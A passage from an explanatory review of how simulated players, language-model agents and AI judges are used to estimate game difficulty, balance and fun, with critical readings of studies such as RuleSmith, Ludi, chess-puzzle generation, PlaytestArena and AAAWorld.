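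They also tested an idea from Kristensen and colleagues' *Estimating player completion rate in mobile puzzle games using reinforcement learning*. An agent with no move limit occasionally takes a very long time to finish a level, which distorts its average, so Kristensen and colleagues looked only at about the best 5% of runs. In *Dream Blast*, this helped with some statistics but not others. The share of goals completed matched human results best when calculated from the top 5% of runs, and the number of moves left matched best when calculated from the top 15%. The agent's pass rate worked best with every run included.

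Together, the changes reduced the mean squared error from 0.0189 to 0.0142, so the typical (root-mean-square) error fell modestly, from about 14 percentage points to 12. These figures are larger than the mean absolute error because squaring gives more weight to large errors. The original agent's pass rate already had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's, so an agent can order the levels fairly well and still make errors of this size.

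A pass rate also depends on who is still playing. People who struggle or get bored tend to quit, so the players who reach level 150 are more skilled and persistent than those who started. More players would fail the same level if it came fifth. The 2020 study modelled this with 2,000 simulated players who differed in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. The simulation improved predictions of how many players would quit at each level, but not of the pass rate. When Roohi and colleagues replaced the agent's difficulty estimates with real pass rates, the mean squared error of the quitting predictions fell by 71%, so much of the remaining error came from the difficulty estimates.

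The conversion formula comes from one game, and it may stop working when new levels introduce new kinds of play. Roohi and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human data and refitting the model when that happens.

### Language models as test players

A language model can play a game from a written description, without special training or a large collection of human moves. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) tried this with *Wordle*, in which players guess a five-letter word and learn which letters are right. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 12 guesses because the models often failed with the usual six. Each model attempted each of 529 puzzles 20 times.

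They compared the simulated players' average number of guesses with people's using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. They also tested a near-optimal program that chooses guesses by calculating which letters are most likely.

| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal solver | 3.55 | 0.08 |
| People | 3.97 | – |
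| GPT-4 with reasoning and expert strategies | 5.12 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 6.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with the rules only | 7.79 | 0.26 |

The solver played best, but its results were the worst guide to which puzzles people found hard. Its average was also closer to people's than any model's was, so players with similar overall skill don't necessarily find the same puzzles hard. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the solver. It always plays a puzzle the same way, so Xiao and Yang ran it once per puzzle and got a whole number, usually with little room to vary. The models' averages over 20 attempts could show finer differences.

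Xiao and Yang compared the health an agent had left after each boss fight in the card game *Slay the Spire* with the share of people who beat that boss. The models won less than 5% of fights with an ordinary deck, so Xiao and Yang gave them a stronger one. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning reached a correlation of 0.87 in the first part of the game and 0.71 in the second. A scripted expert finished its fights with almost as much health, but its correlations were only 0.74 and 0.48.

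These numbers look better than the *Wordle* ones but are based on much less evidence. Each part of the game has only three possible bosses, so there are only three human win rates to predict, and a random ordering would be correct one time in six. The reported significance levels, however, match a calculation that treats 20 fights with each boss as 60 separate data points.

Xiao and Yang recommend using models to compare challenges, and advise against using them to predict the win rate of a single challenge on its own. A studio could test a few challenges on people first, then use a model to estimate how hard new ones are relative to those.

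Newer models are stronger, which helps in some ways but brings back the original problem in others. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models played against simple bots, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. If a tester assumed models were weaker than people and gave them extra help, a game like this would look too easy.

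The gap also varies from game to game. In *Reason to Play* (2026), eight reasoning models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels they attempted. The best came close to human performance on some games, including a version of *Zelda*, but fell far short on others, such as *Lemmings*, which requires multi-step planning. A correction that works for one game may therefore fail for another.

Running a model many times doesn't necessarily simulate many different players, either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites research in which models became more deterministic as they became more capable. Twenty runs of such a model may be closer to one person playing 20 times than to 20 people playing once. This matters for measuring difficulty because a level that every player passes half the time can have the same average pass rate as one that half of players never pass.

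### Estimating balance from win rates

To estimate whether a game is balanced, a program can play both sides many times and count the wins. The count will vary by luck. If one side's true chance of winning is p and the program plays n independent games, the standard error of the observed win rate is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a player's true win rate is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, after 100 games and 0.5 points after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games. The observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so 50 wins in 100 games is compatible with a true win rate of about 40% to 60%.

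Simulating more games reduces the effect of luck on the results but doesn't make the simulated players more like real ones. In a hypothetical duel between Red and Blue, both have an ordinary attack, and if both use it, players of equal skill each win half the time. Blue also has a special attack that takes six quick inputs. Blue wins immediately if the player gets all six right and loses otherwise.

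A beginner who gets each input right 80% of the time will complete the special attack's six inputs 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Beginners do better with the ordinary attack, so their games are even. An expert who gets each input right 98% of the time will complete the special attack 89% of the time (0.98⁶), so experts playing Blue will always use it and win 89% of their games. If a studio simulated 10,000 games between beginners, it would measure a 50% win rate to within about one percentage point and release a game that was badly unfair when experts play.

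### Finding the cause of an imbalance

Restricted play, a method Jaffe and colleagues introduced in 2012, helps testers find what makes a game unfair, which a win rate alone doesn't show. One player follows a restriction, such as never using a particular move, and the tester measures how often that player still wins. In the duel, forbidding the special attack would reduce an expert Blue player's win rate from 89% to 50%, so the attack accounts for the whole advantage. The same restriction would change nothing for beginners, because they already avoid that attack.

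Games between agents with different playing styles can reveal other problems, such as defects in the rules. According to Roohi and colleagues, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues showed this in 2017 with *Ticket to Ride*, a board game about building railway routes.

Strategies can also be unbalanced in a game without opponents. For *The Sims Mobile*, Zhao and colleagues used simulated players to compare how much effort different careers took. An agent that searches for the shortest path finds the minimum effort, which may be misleading. Two careers could look equal because both take at least 100 actions, even if people who choose sensibly without planning ahead need 120 in one and 200 in the other.

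### Tuning the rules with language models

*RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that changes a game's rules until two language-model players win equally often. The test game is *CivMini*, a small strategy game in which an Empire with farmers and soldiers faces Nomads with fast cavalry. Twelve numeric settings, such as damage, health and the cost of new units, give about 19 billion possible rule sets.

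For each rule set, the system plays between 16 and 64 games and calculates a loss:

|w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 × w_D

Here w_E and w_N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and w_D is the share of draws. The loss is zero when each side wins half the games. A search program uses the results so far to choose the next rule set, and plays more games with the rule sets that look promising. Under the researchers' initial rules, the Empire won every game. After 100 rounds of search, it won 51 of 100 new games, and 47.6% of 500 games in a larger test.

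The new games were necessary because the search can pick a rule set that only looked balanced by luck. With 16 games, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so among 100 rule sets, some unbalanced ones will look even. In one run with a different search method, the loss fell to zero during the search, but the Empire then won 57.7% of 300 new games.

The same system also shows how balance depends on the players. The researchers tuned rules for different pairings of a small model and a larger one, then tested each set of rules on other pairings. The table gives the Empire's wins out of 100:

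| Rules tuned for | Both small | Both large | Large Empire, small Nomads | Small Empire, large Nomads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 48 | 55 | 73 | 32 |
| Both large | 53 | 51 | 81 | 24 |
| Small Empire, large Nomads | 81 | 75 | 91 | 47 |

Rules tuned for equal players stayed roughly balanced when both players got stronger or weaker. When only one side had the larger model, that side won more, as a better player should in a fair game. In the bottom row, the search made up for the Empire's weaker player by giving the Empire better rules, so the Empire won at least 75% of games when the players were equal.

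This could also happen by accident. *RuleSmith* uses the same model on both sides and argues that the model's biases should largely cancel out. But they won't cancel if one side is harder to play. A model that handled cavalry badly would lose as the Nomads, and the search would strengthen the Nomads to compensate. People who could handle cavalry would then find them too strong.

Four of the researchers played 60 games against one another under the tuned rules. The Empire won 32, which gives a 95% interval of 41% to 65% for its win rate, so the game could be well balanced or could clearly favor the Empire. Three of the researchers also played the models and beat the larger one in 48 of 60 games, so the tuning relied on players much weaker than these people.

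### Whether players notice

Monte Carlo tree search is a good way to estimate how fair a game is between perfect players, but a game that gives both sides equal chances may still feel unfair to people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares predictions of how far board games favour one side with estimates of what would happen under perfect play. Across 78 games, tree search's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in those estimates, and people's accounted for 62%. Predictions from three language models without dedicated reasoning training accounted for 30% to 40%.

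In *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?*, Rupp, Puddu and colleagues (2024) asked people about levels that a program had balanced. In their game, two players compete for food and water on a 6-by-6 map. A player wins by collecting five pieces of food or outliving the opponent. To balance a level, the program swaps map tiles and runs many games between two copies of a simple scripted agent, repeating this until both copies win equally often.

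The survey had 71 complete responses. Each person played two versions of one level in a random order, without knowing which was which. Three of the four pairs were an unbalanced level and its balanced version. For the fourth, the program took a balanced level and made it unfair again. After each version, people rated the food, the water and the ease of movement for themselves and for their opponent on a scale from −2 to 2, with 0 as the ideal.

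The clearest improvement was in the second pair. The median rating for the player's own movement went from −2 to 0, and the rating for their food went from −1.5 to 1, which is slightly too much. In the first pair, moving one water tile changed the rating for the player's water from −1.5 to 0, but the rating for the opponent's food moved away from the ideal. In the third pair, people thought the opponent could move even more easily than before, though Rupp and colleagues note that this matched the rating for the player's own movement. In the fourth pair, which only 12 people played, no change was statistically significant.

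Rupp and colleagues conclude that balancing improved people's perceptions in most cases. Rupp's doctoral thesis, *Combining Procedural Content Generation and Heuristic Simulations for Automated Game Balancing* (2025), describes this as statistically proven, but the evidence is weaker than that. Rupp and colleagues ran 24 tests, six for each pair of levels, and nine gave a p-value below 0.05. About one would be expected to do so by chance if balancing had no effect. They chose not to correct for the number of tests because the groups were small and a correction could have hidden real effects. With the common Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only two results remain significant, both from the second pair of levels.

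The program balanced the levels so that two identical scripted agents had equal chances, but in the survey a person played against one of those agents. The script always goes for the nearest food, while people learn and change their approach. The ratings of food, water and movement therefore can't show whether two people would win equally often on these levels.

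## Can a program measure whether a game is fun?

A program can measure fun only through a proxy, such as how often the lead changes or how long an agent takes to learn the game. Researchers have proposed several proxies, most based on a sensible theory, but each would give some dull games a high score. So far, the proxies have been most useful for shortening a list of candidate games that people then judge.

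### Watching how matches unfold

In 2007, Browne's program Ludi invented board games by breeding existing ones. It stored each game's rules as a tree. The tree for Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, has branches for the two players, the 3-by-3 board and the winning condition of three in a row. Ludi made new games by swapping branches between trees and changing branches at random. AI players then tested each game by playing it against one another.

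In *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne's program Ludi first used a "playability filter" to discard games with serious flaws. It then gave the rest a weighted score on functional and aesthetic criteria that Browne had based on players' preferences. The theory is that matches of good games share measurable features, so a program can recognise a good game by playing it against itself enough times.

Ludi started with 79 games and produced 1,389 new ones with valid rules, but Browne counted only 19 of them as playable. Ludi and the human testers both ranked a game called Ndengrod first. Yavalath came second with the testers and fourth with Ludi. The Spanish publisher nestorgames released both games, changing Ndengrod's name to Pentalath.

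In Yavalath, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but a player who makes three in a row without making four loses. These rules let players force each other's moves. If White has two stones, a gap and a third stone in a line, White threatens to win by filling the gap. Black has to fill it first, and loses if that stone completes a line of exactly three black stones. By 2012, users of the website BoardGameGeek had ranked Yavalath 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games.

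Ludi could clearly produce a game that people like, but it's less clear how well its score identifies such games. Browne wrote this account as a prize entry, and it concentrates on the best results. The reported correlation between Ludi's rankings and the players' is good, but only 19 games were playable enough to rank.

A dull game could also do well on criteria like these. Suppose they reward uncertainty, frequent changes of lead and matches of reasonable length. Imagine a game in which players take turns placing stones on a 6-by-6 board until it is full, and a formula too complicated for anyone to follow determines who is ahead. The lead would keep changing, nobody would know the winner until the end, and every match would last 36 moves. But the game would be dull, because players could do no better than place their stones at random.

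### Measuring how an agent learns

In 2008, Togelius and Schmidhuber used a learning agent to score games similar to *Pac-Man*. They based the scoring on the idea that people enjoy a game while they are getting better at it, so a good game should be one that the agent learns to win, but not straight away.

A memory test can fit this description. Imagine a corridor with 20 pairs of doors, where one door in each pair leads onward and the other sends the player back to the start. A player who always guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting through on any attempt. A player who remembers each mistake will make ten on average, so they will get through on about the 11th attempt. The agent would improve steadily, as the theory requires, but for a person this would be like memorising a phone number by trial and error.

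The score also depends on what the learner already knows. An agent that starts with no knowledge may need thousands of attempts to discover that a key opens a door. People already know this, so a game that looks pleasantly challenging for the agent may leave them with nothing to learn.

### Comparing strong and weak players

If a game is pure luck or offers no real choices, a good player does no better than a poor one. This suggests looking for games in which a strong algorithm beats a weak one by a wide margin.

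Zhang, Bai and Liu (2022), in *Generating Game Levels of Diverse Behaviour Engagement*, applied a similar idea to *Super Mario Bros.* They compared an A* agent with a copy that could search only half as far ahead. On a scale where higher is better, a level gets the top score of 1 if the first agent finishes it and the second doesn't. Otherwise, the score is the share of the level that the first agent completes minus the share that the second completes. If they complete 80% and 50%, the level scores 0.3.

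When the agents favored collecting coins, the levels that scored highest on this measure had more and wider gaps than levels chosen for the number of jumps. Some coins in these levels were near gaps and dangerous to collect. This suggests the measure can find levels that need planning. But Zhang and colleagues measured "engagement" by what agents did, such as jumping, killing monsters and collecting coins, which doesn't show that people would enjoy the levels.

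The formula also treats some very different levels alike. A level gets the top score whether the short-sighted agent fails at the first obstacle or one step before the exit.

A dull level could score well. Suppose a level splits into two identical tunnels, one of which ends in a pit. The far-sighted agent sees the pit before it chooses, while the short-sighted agent can't and goes the wrong way, so the level gets the top score. But a person whose screen shows only the entrances would have to guess. By the same idea, a two-player race to multiply three-digit numbers would score well because the stronger player would nearly always win, but few people would want to play it again.

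### Sending an agent to explore

Some games are enjoyable mainly because there is a lot to discover. *Evaluating Environments Using Exploratory Agents* (Khaleque, Cook and Gow, 2024) describes an agent built for these games, which scores the directions it can see and walks towards the best one. Depending on the version, a direction scores higher if it has features such as rising ground, large objects or groups of objects.

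Khaleque and colleagues tested the agent on ten levels from two generators that used the same 35 tiles. One generator was more likely to place slopes and decorated tiles, and the researchers labelled its five levels engaging. The other made emptier or more repetitive levels, which they labelled unengaging. Each version of the agent explored every level for three minutes from each of three starting points. A formula then combined how much of the map the agent covered, how many objects it approached, how unpredictable its path was, how much novelty it encountered and how highly it scored the directions it took.

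The engaging levels averaged 0.808 and the unengaging ones 0.494. Every engaging level scored higher than every unengaging one, although the lowest engaging level (0.702) was close to the highest unengaging one (0.673). If the scores were unrelated to the generator, a separation this complete in the predicted direction would happen once in 252 times, so the agent was detecting a real difference.

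The agent favours varied objects and raised ground, which the generator of the "engaging" levels was more likely to provide. The experiment therefore shows only that the agent can detect features the researchers put there. No people played the levels, and Khaleque and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with human players in future work.

They also expected the agent to cover more ground and follow a less random path in the engaging levels, but found no significant difference in either. They suggest that coverage was similar because the agent could move around both kinds of level equally easily.

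A furniture warehouse on a hillside could score well on this formula, even though a person would soon realise that there was nothing to find. It would have plenty of slopes and large objects in groups. Each type of object also regains its novelty score within seconds of leaving the agent's view, so a few kinds of wardrobe could keep scoring as novel.

### Creative chess puzzles

Chess is a better test of these ideas because chess programs are very strong and experts can judge a puzzle. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained several models on about 4.4 million puzzles from the website Lichess (*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, 2025). They then used reinforcement learning to make one of the models produce more puzzles with a single, surprising solution.

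A program can check whether a chess position is legal. To check that a puzzle has only one solution, *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) uses the chess engine Stockfish. If there is a forced checkmate within 15 moves, the check looks for any other way to force one. Otherwise, it compares Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after the best move and after the second-best. The best move has to be at least 0.5 better on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the paper's conversion from pawns to this scale, a move that leaves the player three pawns ahead passes if the next best move leaves the game level.

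The cut-off is still a choice, and Lichess itself uses 0.7. But Stockfish is so strong that the move it rates best is usually the best move. It is much harder to measure whether a person would find that move surprising.

Feng and colleagues approximated this by how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the solution. The idea is that a shallow search resembles a player's first impression. In Selkee and colleagues' version, the score is:

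0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

Here d is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the move, and v is the value of any piece the move captures. The score includes v because players naturally consider captures. A position passes if its score is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish first finds it at depth 7 or later, while a move that captures a queen, worth 9, must first be found at depth 13 or later.

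Feng and colleagues set the weights using 84 positions that they had sorted by hand into surprising and unsurprising. They then tested several scoring rules on 41 other positions, using average precision, which is 1 if a rule ranks every surprising position above every unsurprising one. The chosen rule scored 0.74, compared with a little over 0.5 for a random order. The 0.74 probably overstates how well the rule works, because they chose the rule for its performance on those same 41 positions.

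Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.29, but its correlation with popularity, which is based on users' votes, was 0.01. The score would therefore be almost no help in predicting which puzzles people liked.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed both checks from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.1% of Lichess puzzles that pass. To find out whether the puzzles were any good, Feng and colleagues asked eight experts to rate 40 of them from 0 to 3. There were ten from each of four sources, and all 40 had passed both checks:

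| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| AI, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| AI, selected by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The AI puzzles that a program selected scored higher than the Lichess puzzles on all three measures but lower than the book puzzles. Only the AI puzzles that people selected scored higher than the book puzzles, and the difference was small on creativity and counter-intuitiveness. Each source had only ten puzzles, so a different selection could easily change that difference.

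A high score does not guarantee that a puzzle is fun. The Lichess puzzles were among the highest scorers in a sample of a million with the right themes, yet experts rated them 1.49 for fun, about one point below the hand-picked puzzles. A position can also score high because Stockfish takes longer to solve it, and some generated positions took longer only because the losing side could delay defeat with pointless checks. Such puzzles are tedious and may not surprise anyone.

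### When experts disagree

The hand-picked puzzles came from a booklet that three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also reviewed. The three rarely agreed on which puzzles were best, according to *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). Sadler, for example, preferred natural positions that could come from a sensible game, and lost interest if a complicated solution gained only a pawn.

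All three reviewers did admire one puzzle. White gives up both rooks, its most active pieces, then quietly moves the queen from one end of the board to the other. Black can take the rooks but can't stop the attack that follows. The reviewers liked the unlikely sacrifice and the long queen move, which people tend to overlook.

They responded positively overall but found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Two of them, Avni and Levitt, were not entirely independent judges. Feng and colleagues had taken examples and themes from these two judges' books, so the booklet was partly built to their taste.

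A single score is less useful when people disagree about which puzzles are fun. If one expert loves a puzzle and another finds it artificial, a program that predicts the average will be wrong about both. It may still be useful to a website with thousands of users, but it will miss puzzles that a few people would love.

Different measures of the same quality can also give conflicting results. Selkee and colleagues built a model that generates puzzles on a requested theme, such as a fork or a sacrifice. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its positions with a unique solution and the right theme from 22% to 42%. The average counter-intuitiveness score of those positions rose slightly, but among all positions with a unique solution, the share scoring above the cut-off for counter-intuitiveness fell from 0.93% to 0.36%.

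### Asking a model what is interesting

Feng and colleagues also wrote programs to detect themes that chess authors consider beautiful. One searched for attacking retreats, in which a piece moves back to prepare an attack. It kept flagging retreats that only saved a piece from capture. After several corrections, it still couldn't distinguish puzzles built around the retreat from those where it was a minor detail.

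A language model might be better at such distinctions because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about what makes things interesting. Feng and colleagues cite OMNI (2023) and OMNI-EPIC (2024), which rely on what their titles call "models of human notions of interestingness". On the website Picbreeder, people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Selkee and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Earle and colleagues (2026) replaced those people with models that can interpret images.

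Asking a model whether a game is interesting avoids having to define interestingness in a formula, but the model's rating may depend more on the game's description than on how it plays. For example, suppose players trade their memories to merchants and slowly forget who they are. A model that read only this premise would probably find it intriguing and rate the game highly. But if the least valuable memory always buys the best item, players will make the same choice every time. Even a model that read the rules might not notice this problem without playing. Only people who have played the game can judge whether the model's rating is right.

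### Removing bad games

A defender of these proxies could accept all the dull examples and still argue that a proxy is useful if it removes enough bad games, even if it can't recognise good ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 games, 20 of them good, and a filter keeps 18 of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. That leaves 67 games, 49 of them bad, so a program that labelled all 67 good would usually be wrong. But a designer would have 67 games to try instead of 1,000, and more than a quarter would be good.

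Ludi supports this reply. Its playability filter removed about 98% of the new games, and a publisher wanted two of the few that remained. The chess booklet also supports it. Veeriah and colleagues started with about 4 million positions, too many to review by hand. They ranked them by score, sorted them by theme and looked at the top 50 for each. The theme detectors were imprecise on their own but worked much better after this ranking. People then made the final selection, which the experts found more fun than the program's.

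The exploratory agent offers weaker support for the idea that a program can measure fun. It might help a studio discard empty levels, but without human ratings the studio can't know whether players would dislike the discarded levels.

Filters also throw away good work, which is easy to miss if you see only what gets through. Some of the examples in the chess books failed Feng and colleagues' checks because Stockfish found another solution or the puzzle didn't fit its theme. A filter can even remove a whole kind of puzzle. None of the Lichess examples of three checkmate patterns, including Anastasia's mate and the hook mate, scored as counter-intuitive, and the model trained with reinforcement learning produced no qualifying puzzles with those patterns.

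Selkee and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each puzzle only with others on the same requested theme. One-move checkmates almost never count as counter-intuitive, so they would lose out if compared with longer puzzles. With separate comparisons, the model kept making them.

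## How well do AI agents judge games written by AI?

AI agents agree with people fairly well about whether a generated game does a particular thing, such as ending when the player runs out of lives. They agree with people much less about how good the game is. An agent's judgment also depends on how well it plays, because it can't check a boss fight it never reaches.

The generators here are coding agents, language models that write files, run programs and revise the results. They can test their own games, but *GameSWE* (2026), which ran agents' code inside 12 live games, found that the agents' own checks often missed failures. Researchers have therefore built separate judges.

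### Playing through the screen

*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PlaytestArena, a set of 200 tasks in eight genres. In each task, a generator has to make a game that runs in a web browser. Experts wrote a rubric for every task, with 1,548 criteria in all, or about eight per game. Each criterion had to describe one behaviour a player could see on screen. The experts accepted "the spawn rate increases each wave" but rejected "the difficulty curve feels right", because the second is a judgement of quality.

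The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which plays through screenshots, clicks and key presses. It has the task's prompt, the rubric and ten minutes with the game. If one criterion is that enemies move towards the player, a session might go like this:

1. The judge opens the game and waits a moment, in case a still picture is only a loading screen.
2. It clicks the start button and checks that the screen changes.
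3. It tries the controls, holding each key long enough to see the character move.
4. When an enemy appears, it notes where the enemy and the player are, then moves the player to the other side of the screen.
5. If the next few screenshots show the enemy following, the criterion passes. If the enemy stays still after several tries, the criterion fails.
6. The judge marks the other criteria in the same way. A game that passes six out of eight scores 75%.

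*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for evidence. Its judge has to record the state before an action, the action and the visible result. It may read the source code to explain a failure, but not to prove that something works. It can also mark a behaviour as "unverified", so a judge that never wins doesn't have to guess whether the game has a victory screen.

### Agreement on specific behaviours

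To check PlaytestArena's judge, three people marked the same rubrics for all 200 games. They also had ten minutes per game and didn't know the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a criterion | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Rank correlation of game scores | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On these measures, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge one set of games made by three systems. The three judges' average scores for a system differed by up to 4.6 percentage points, but all three judges ranked the systems in the same order.

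You et al. had an AI judge give each game a broader verdict of excellent, usable or unusable. Their human reviewers counted a game as usable if a player could start it, play it and reach an ending. Across 43 games, the judge agreed with them about whether a game was usable 66.7% of the time at a medium reasoning setting and 85.0% at the highest. With so few games, the second figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

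The judge and people agreed on the exact label only 50.0% of the time, even at the highest setting. In 12 cases, people rated a game excellent and the judge rated it usable. The judge was much better at recognising playable games than at distinguishing good games from adequate ones.

### When the judge plays badly

Before building PlaytestArena, Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could play at all. Three agents and three people attempted 118 levels from 20 fairly simple games. The table gives the share of levels that each passed at least once in ten attempts:

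| Genre | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 84% | 82% | 76% | 96% |
| Puzzle | 81% | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| Strategy | 78% | 79% | 69% | 94% |
| Management | 72% | 71% | 62% | 89% |
| Platformer | 64% | 66% | 55% | 87% |

The gap was widest on platformers, which need precisely timed jumps, and where even the best agent was 21 points behind people. The researchers left action and shooter games out of this test because the agents' slow reactions would have affected the results too much. PlaytestArena includes both genres, so its judge has to mark kinds of games that this test didn't cover.

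If an agent keeps missing a jump, the gap may be too wide or the agent may be pressing the key too late. Huang and colleagues inspected 50 play sessions to see how often the agent was at fault. In 46, it understood the goal, played sensibly and reached valid states of the game. In one of the failures they describe, the agent overlooked a small, low-contrast button and concluded that the game couldn't start. In one platformer, the agent couldn't tell whether the timing was too strict or its own reactions were too slow.

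The faults an agent reports also depend on the underlying model. In a separate system, Play2Code, agents without a rubric played games and suggested fixes for the next version. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken functions and unresponsive controls. A comparable share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comments was about pacing, difficulty and how the game felt. Nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. But each model also made the games it tested, so Kimi K2.5 may have criticised appearance because its games looked worse.

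### Starting in the middle of a game

An agent that has to play its way to the final boss may never get there. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the game directly to the state being tested.

First, a language model breaks the game's written specification into short checks. Each check has three parts: a starting state P, a short sequence of actions a, and an expected result Q. This follows Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about programs, in which {P} C {Q} means that if P is true and the program C runs to completion, Q will be true afterwards. For a boss fight, the check might be:

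- P: the boss has 10 health, and the player is beside it with a sword that does 10 damage.
- a: attack once.
- Q: the boss dies and the victory screen appears.

Next, an agent reads the game's source code to find out how it stores health, positions and quest progress. It launches the game and changes those values while the game runs, so that the boss exists, the player is in the arena and the quest has reached the right stage. It then triggers the attack. A model compares the screenshots and logs with the expected result, and where possible a program also checks the values directly. Each check runs in its own copy of the game, so many can run at once.

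The researchers tested this on 100 browser games that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Three experts played each game and voted on whether it satisfied each element of its specification. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the method agreed with the experts on 92.2% of elements and took about seven minutes per game. An agent that had to reach everything by playing agreed on 58.8% and took about two hours.

The playing agent left many elements unverified, and these counted as disagreements with the experts. When it did pass an element, the experts agreed 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the faster method.

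The 92.2% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most elements were sound. The reported figures imply that the experts passed about 81% of them, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with the experts that often. They also imply that the method passed about 40% of the elements that the experts failed. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.70, which is good but far from perfect. The method misses some faults partly because it passes any element unless a check exposes a problem, and the model may not have written a check for every way the element could fail.

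Setting the game's state directly also doesn't test whether a player can reach that state. The boss fight could pass its check even if the door to the arena never opens, so the door needs a separate check. The method requires the source code, and Jia and colleagues tried it only on browser games.

You et al. also let their judge set up game states, but it has to confirm that the new state is in effect and perform the last step with ordinary clicks or key presses. In a gold-mining game, the hook moved too fast for the judge to make reliable progress, so the judge set up a state in which the player could clear the level. This exposed a fault in which the game declared failure when the countdown ended, even though the player had reached the target score.

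### Judging from recordings

An AI judge can assess a game without playing it if it has a recording of play. In Luo, Wang and colleagues' *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), the generator submits a game together with recorded mouse and keyboard inputs that demonstrate it. A program replays the inputs, and a model scores the game against a rubric using two frames per second of the resulting video. The judge doesn't need to be able to play, but the generator chooses what the judge sees and could leave out a broken level.

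GPT-5.5's scores barely changed when it judged the same recordings ten times, so it was consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. In a small comparison on games from three genres, its average score was 26.0 out of 100, while people's was 22.7. It scored both content and art five to six points higher than people did, but it scored how clearly the visuals showed the state of play about six points lower. These differences partly offset each other, so the overall scores understate the disagreement.

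Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Game*, compared a model that watches video with programs that run the game and read its internal state. The generator labels the important objects, such as the player and the hazards, so that the same test can work on games with very different code. To test spikes, for instance, a program can detect when the player touches them and check that the player then loses health or dies. People had labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 games as correct or faulty:

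| | Programs | Video judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviours accepted | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Faulty behaviours detected | 94.3% | 75.4% |

The video judge missed about a quarter of the faults, while the programs missed about one in 17. A video may show spikes on the ground without showing what happens when the player touches them. The researchers also ran each demonstration without any input. They gave a demonstration no credit if the game still reached the same result, because the player's actions hadn't caused it.

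Programs can't assess whether a game looks good. The model did better at this, and its visual quality scores across 200 clips had a rank correlation of 0.829 with people's ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using programs to judge how a game behaves and a model to judge how it looks.

Even so, a model may pick the wrong winner when two systems are close. In *Game-Creation-Agents*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared their system with OpenGame on 20 pairs of games. A judge based on GPT-5.6 scored OpenGame slightly higher for art and presentation, 0.827 against 0.797 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ten people rated it lower, 3.03 against 3.57 out of 5. Of the five qualities people rated, this one had the largest gap between the systems in the human ratings.

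### A working game and a good game

The largest comparison with human opinion is Zhou, Ma and colleagues' *AAAWorld* (2026). They asked models to build 3D browser games that borrowed the main mechanics of commercial games such as *Planet Zoo*. Their main study covers 979 playable versions from 135 tasks, with 11,794 ratings from 63 people and at least ten ratings for each version. Before playing, the raters read a description of the commercial game and watched a video of it. They then scored the generated game from 0 to 100 on how close it came to the original in quality.

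The automated judge was an agent running GPT-6 Astra. It first ran six basic tests, such as whether the page opened and the picture wasn't blank, and a game that failed any of them scored zero. It then went through a checklist of 41 items, skipping any that didn't apply. Forty of the 100 points were for loading, drawing the scene and getting into play. Other items covered whether the keys worked, the score changed and the game restarted cleanly.

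The average version scored 84.8 on the checklist and 39.9 with people. The two sets of scores put the games in very different orders:

| Checklist score | Versions | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 979 | 0.174 |
| 80 or more | 715 | 0.025 |
| 90 or more | 429 | −0.078 |
| 95 or more | 46 | −0.351 |

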